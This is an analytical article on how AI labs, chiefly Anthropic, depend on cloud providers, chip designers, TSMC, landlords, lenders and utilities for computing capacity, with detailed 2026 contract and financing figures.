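Anthropic needs the providers' money much less than it did. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November. That should help it refuse the next offer that combines an investment with a huge cloud order. The money helps less with getting chips and finished data centers, which are scarce even for rich companies.

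Cloud providers and labs depend on each other. 陆 estimates that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026. The estimate is rough because Microsoft's total AI revenue is itself extrapolated from a growth rate. SpaceX disclosed that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic. Losing that customer would cost SpaceX about $5 billion a quarter until it found replacements.

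Providers also have reputations to protect. SpaceX now earns its AI money mainly by renting out data centers, with Google and the AI developer Reflection AI among its other customers, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). If SpaceX threw out Anthropic to make room for Grok, those customers would have reason to look elsewhere. Providers take financial risks too. They have to build or buy the capacity they have promised, and their profit depends on what that costs, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

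Providers are also trying to depend less on any one lab. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own. As these models improve, Microsoft will have less to lose from a dispute with OpenAI and more reason to keep chips for itself.

The risk of losing Anthropic's revenue restrains SpaceX more than it restrains Google and Amazon. Anthropic will soon be able to end its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, but it can end its contracts with Google and Amazon only if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Google or Amazon could be slow to offer extra machines, or learn from Anthropic's usage, without committing such a breach, and Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments.

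## Whom does a lab still depend on once it has its own sites?

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). So for Anthropic, getting its own sites mostly means signing contracts with other companies. It will rely less on a hyperscaler for machines but deal more directly with the companies that provide chips, buildings, loans and electricity.

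### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In the autumn of 2026, reporters gave very different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. The company's October prospectus left the total blank (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*), so reporters added up the deals themselves and counted different things.

| Total | What it counts | What it leaves out |
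|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Deals with six suppliers in a confidential September draft | Nscale, Lambda, building leases and later increases |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031 | Unclear |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal with a stated or estimated amount in the October prospectus | Deals that the prospectus mentions but doesn't describe |
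| $895.4 billion, later $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases | Deals without a fixed dollar amount |

CNA gives the lowest total, and its amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD do add up to $518 billion. Forlini gives the next range and dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which is probably a slip, because Anthropic signed most of its largest contracts in 2026. Tom's Hardware and MarketWatch each reached about $800 billion by adding minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates, so their sum is a poor guide to what Anthropic has to pay.

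Anthropic disclosed its total compute commitments in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports the original figure of $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amended figure of $900.9 billion. The amended figure is the best total to use, since it includes leases and smaller deals. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without fixed amounts, mostly for more of Google's TPUs and for AMD's chips, which would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

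About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is in deals that someone can end or that depend on a condition, and the rest is in deals that are much harder to get out of.

The next table lists the largest suppliers that Anthropic names. Most amounts come from Tom's Hardware, but the Google figure is the newer one from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

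| Supplier | Amount | Term | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Google's TPUs |
| Google | $121.3 billion | To 2033 | Google's TPUs |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Nvidia |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To 2036 | Amazon's Trainium, among others |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To 2033 | Nvidia |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Nvidia |
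| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Nvidia |
| Sum | $643.8 billion | | |

These amounts don't appear to overlap. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion of the sum, so 57% lies outside the hyperscalers. The outside share would be 69% of the full $895.4 billion if the remaining $250 billion or so includes no further deals with those three. The remainder presumably covers building leases, power contracts and smaller deals, such as one with the neocloud CoreWeave that capefearadvisors puts at $6.8 billion.

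Forlini reports $125.2 billion of lease payments over five years under Anthropic Direct, and CNA's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* describes the same sum as a lease of TPUs. This sum is almost certainly part of the table's $161.2 billion, because the remaining $36 billion is exactly what Anthropic will pay over five years for Big Sky's chips at River Bend and three other sites. The biggest known expense of Anthropic's own sites is therefore chips that Google designed.

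Anthropic looks less independent when the contracts are grouped by chip designer. Google's TPUs account for 44% of the $643.8 billion, Nvidia's chips for 39%, and the Amazon contract for the remaining 17%. All the contracts in the table with companies that aren't hyperscalers are for Google or Nvidia chips.

### Chip designers

Chips cost far more than the building around them. Nscale's planned 1.35-gigawatt Monarch campus is estimated to cost $71 billion, with about two-thirds of that ($47 billion) going to AI processors, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*.

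A chip designer normally has little power over chips it has already delivered, beyond deciding how long to update their software and firmware. But it decides who gets its next chips and at what price. A lab would probably need one to two years to replace a major designer. Anthropic, for example, usually orders its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and it would also have to adapt its software.

A lab that controls its own site may become more dependent on the chip designer. When a cloud contract ends, the lab can move to another kind of chip, and the provider has to find a use for the old machines. A lab that leases its own chips for five years has to keep paying even if a much better chip comes out in the second year. The building can also limit the lab's choice, because different chips need different racks, power and cooling. OpenAI's all-Nvidia campus at PORTS-Pike is an extreme case.

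A lab can depend on Google or Amazon for both chips and cloud services, since each company designs chips and runs a cloud. Amazon has mostly offered its Trainium chips through its own cloud, so a lab that left Amazon's cloud would probably have to give up the chips as well. Google now lets Anthropic use TPUs in other companies' buildings. This keeps Google's administrators away from the machines, but Anthropic still needs Google to design the next generation of chips.

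#### Broadcom

Broadcom helps Google design TPUs, supplies the hardware to Anthropic, arranges the leases and has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay for them. CNA reports that Anthropic warns investors that these roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect its access to computing. For example, if Anthropic wanted to buy fewer TPUs and more of another chip, it would be asking its lender to accept a smaller order.

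Anthropic's dependence on Broadcom is likely to grow. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that Broadcom chips will provide more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade, and that Nvidia's share will peak in 2027. It also expects Anthropic to do more of its own building, so by 2030 Anthropic could have largely left the hyperscalers' data centers and still rely on one company for most of its chips.

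Broadcom also needs Anthropic, which should become its largest computing customer in 2027. Broadcom would lose a lot of money by cutting off a customer of that size, particularly one that owes it money. So a sudden refusal to sell is a smaller danger to Anthropic than a higher price for the second generation of chips, which Anthropic will need to fill empty racks.

### One manufacturer in Taiwan

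TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the leading AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so a lab that buys from all four still depends on TSMC. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another means redoing and testing much of the design. That would probably take years, and the other manufacturers might not have enough capacity.

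TSMC sells to chip designers and doesn't compete with the labs, so it has little reason to treat one lab worse than another. An earthquake or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan is a more serious concern, since either could stop deliveries to every lab at once.

Having its own site doesn't help a lab get new chips in such a crisis. It could help the lab keep the chips it already uses, because a hyperscaler might take back rented chips when a contract ends. A lab with several years left on its chip leases could keep working with the machines it has, though it couldn't grow.

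### Builders and landlords

Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts with former cryptocurrency miners, data center startups, chipmakers and large technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Anthropic also bought some data center equipment itself to speed up construction and looked at converting old coal plants and factories.

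A builder's main leverage over a lab is control of the schedule. If a data hall opens six months late, the lab has no quick substitute. Replacing a builder halfway through a project would take many months, and starting again elsewhere would take years, because a new site needs land, permits, a power connection and workers. Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's computing, said in September that the industry had "a huge shortage of the power and labor" it needs.

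After the building opens, the landlord can refuse changes or demand tougher terms when the lease ends. A 20-year lease delays that renegotiation but makes it harder to leave a bad landlord. A hyperscaler with many data centers can move a customer to another building, but a lab with a handful of sites may be unable to move its own work, so in this respect a lab-controlled site makes the lab more dependent on its landlord.

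Anthropic reduces its risk by leasing from many landlords, but some of them are very new companies. Forkast describes an arrangement called Volta that involves a seven-month-old startup. J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if its customer doesn't. The letter protects the other parties' money, but it doesn't prevent construction delays.

### Lenders and guarantors

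A hyperscaler buys machines with its own money or credit, then rents them to the lab. At a lab-controlled site, the lab's own ability to pay matters much more. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Anthropic has therefore run into the same problem that stopped OpenAI from financing data centers in 2025, and has solved it with guarantees from other companies.

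In one of the chip deals, described by the research organization Epoch AI, Anthropic first commits to leasing TPUs for five years. A company set up for the purpose then borrows from investors, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt with interest. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Broadcom backs $30 billion of this, which lowered the interest rate on most of the money.

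Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. So some lenders will accept Anthropic's promise alone, but their loans made up only 13% of the deal.

In a later deal, worth $63 billion, Broadcom guarantees part of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders sell the equipment and Broadcom covers any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. Suppose Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion. The guaranteed amount would be $29 billion, so Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

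Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them. This helps explain why lenders want Broadcom's guarantee. The guarantee also limits Anthropic's choice of equipment, since Broadcom has no obvious reason to back loans for a rival's chips. A lab that can't borrow cheaply without a supplier's guarantee has to buy from a supplier willing to provide one. Google and AMD also tie some of their funding to leases or to getting their own equipment running.

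#### Paying for chips that can't run yet

A lab with its own sites also takes on the risk that the building, chips and power won't be ready at the same time. Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so Nscale loses income if the building is late. Under Anthropic Direct, a separate company provides each part, and the chip owner may want its rent even if the builder hasn't finished.

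Rent on Big Sky's chips is about $7.2 billion a year, or $600 million a month, across four sites. If the rent began when the chips arrived and all four buildings were three months late, Anthropic would owe $1.8 billion for chips it couldn't use. Anthropic could try to negotiate a contract that ties the first payment to the building's opening, but the chip owner has its own debts to repay and may refuse.

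Chip leases last about five years, while some building and power contracts last 20. 22V Research estimates that a powered shell, a building with electricity but no chips, costs about $2 million a year per megawatt. At that price, the 401 megawatts in Kentucky would cost about $800 million a year. When the first chip lease ended, Anthropic would still owe roughly $12 billion for the building and would need to find new chips, and possibly new lenders, to use it.

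That shell price also explains why a lab might accept these risks. The neoclouds Nscale and Lambda charge about $16 million a year per megawatt for computing on Nvidia's new chips, according to 22V Research. A lab that rents the shell directly can spend up to $14 million a year per megawatt on chips, networking and staff before its total cost exceeds that price.

#### Could lenders stop Anthropic?

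Lenders can refuse new money, raise the interest rate or demand early repayment after a default. Anthropic warns that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately, and that it might then have limited use of Broadcom's $42 billion loan. The loan would therefore be hardest to use when Anthropic needed it most. UA.News reports that the interest rate is 9% and rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, and that Broadcom could then also convert the debt into shares at 85% of the market price.

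Anthropic is in no immediate financial danger. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit, against $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months. It has since raised more from its stock market listing, which it said could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and lenders.

Payments after the first 12 months are harder to predict. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, which leaves about $381 billion for the three and a quarter years after those 12 months, or $117 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue has been growing very fast, but it has to keep growing for several years for Anthropic to meet these payments without raising more money.

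Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. By his account, growth has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being even slower. How often Anthropic would need leniency from its lenders depends on how accurate those forecasts are.

### Electricity

A utility can delay a connection, limit how much power a site draws or require the lab to pay for new lines. A site can't easily change utilities, because in most places one company owns the wires. Anthropic lists delays to power connections among the risks in its prospectus and names permits, lawsuits and supply problems as causes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

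Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and twice as much in 2027, according to The Indian Express. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives higher figures of 5 gigawatts in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. River Bend's 245 megawatts would be about 5% to 7% of the 2026 capacity, so Anthropic would need many more sites like it, each with its own power connection, before it could do without cloud providers.

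When a lab rents from a hyperscaler, the provider handles most of these negotiations. A lab with its own site has to deal with the utility itself or rely on its landlord to. It also becomes a visible target for complaints about electricity prices. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and to cut its power use during peak demand. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers. IBTimes UK describes these orders as part of a wider dispute over who should pay. New rules could make connections faster or more expensive, and labs don't control the outcome.

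#### Generating its own power

Anthropic has also begun to buy its own power equipment. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, calls the deal the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company. On-site generators could let a data center open before its grid connection is ready and keep running if the utility cuts the supply.

On-site generators need gas, usually from a pipeline that another company owns, as well as spare parts and trained mechanics. A site with both a grid connection and its own generators depends much less on any one supplier than a site with only one of them. If Anthropic uses generators to avoid the grid entirely, it will mostly have replaced its dependence on a utility with dependence on a gas supplier.

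### Selling through the clouds

A lab with its own data center still depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the customers it reaches through them. If one of them stopped promoting Claude, Anthropic could take years to win back the affected customers through direct sales, because large companies are slow to change suppliers.

These sales also limit how much computing a lab can move. Anthropic probably has to keep running Claude on Amazon's machines for businesses that want their data to stay there, even if it has spare machines at River Bend.

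### Moving work between chips

Anthropic's best protection against a difficult supplier is probably its software for dividing work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that this software took "years of significant investment to build". The model's weights are fairly easy to move to another kind of chip, but engineers have to rewrite and tune the programs that do the calculations, because each kind of chip has its own instructions, memory layout and way of connecting to its neighbors. They then have to check that the model still behaves the same way.

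A lab can move the work of answering customers much more easily than it can move a training run. Each answer is a separate task that any free machine can handle. A training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months, and moving it partway through risks delays and small numerical differences that are hard to diagnose. A lab therefore depends more on a supplier that hosts its training than on one that only handles customer requests.

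The software also works in rented clouds, so a lab can benefit from it without owning sites. It lets Anthropic credibly threaten to take its next order elsewhere. But it doesn't increase the supply of chips, so in a shortage, even a lab that can use any chip has to pay whatever the owners of the remaining ones charge. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing, which the company named as one of the main reasons for an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo.

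Minimum payments also weaken the threat, so the software is most useful for new orders and for contracts that Anthropic can cancel, such as the one with SpaceX.

Buying from several suppliers has a similar limit. Forkast counts seven ways in which Anthropic finances its computing. This variety protects Anthropic against the failure of one landlord or lender, but less against problems further up the supply chain. A shortage of Nvidia's chips, for example, would affect SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda.

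### OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI is designing its own chips to try to get more control. In October 2025, it and Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of these chips, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. Broadcom helps develop the chips and supplies networking equipment.

It isn't clear how many of its own chips, if any, OpenAI was using at the end of 2026, but its August agreement for PORTS-Pike suggests that it wasn't planning to replace Nvidia soon.

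Such a chip could still help OpenAI. The company can leave out features it doesn't need, add the security features that Nvidia hasn't built, and use the chip to negotiate prices with Nvidia. Even a small number of working chips might be enough to help in those negotiations. But designing the chip is expensive, the first version may perform badly, and OpenAI would depend on Broadcom and a chip factory to produce it. Broadcom would then be a critical supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two labs might compete for its attention.

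### The largest owners: xAI and Google

SpaceX, which now includes xAI, owns the machines it rents to Anthropic. It can train Grok without a cloud provider's permission and charge a rival for capacity it isn't using. This makes it more independent than either OpenAI or Anthropic.

SpaceX bought its chips from Nvidia and will need Nvidia again when those chips become outdated. It also needs investors, and raised $86 billion from its stock market listing in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It depends on a competitor too, since about a third of its revenue now comes from Anthropic.

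Google comes closest to controlling the whole chain, from chip design to the cloud, and its credit is good enough to guarantee other companies' leases. It can hold out against a supplier that asks too much.

Google still depends on TSMC to manufacture its TPUs, and it has worked with Broadcom on several generations of them. It also needs utilities to connect its data centers to the grid. If TSMC's factories stopped, Google could probably hold out longer than Anthropic because it has more machines and more money, but both companies would have to wait for the same factories to reopen.
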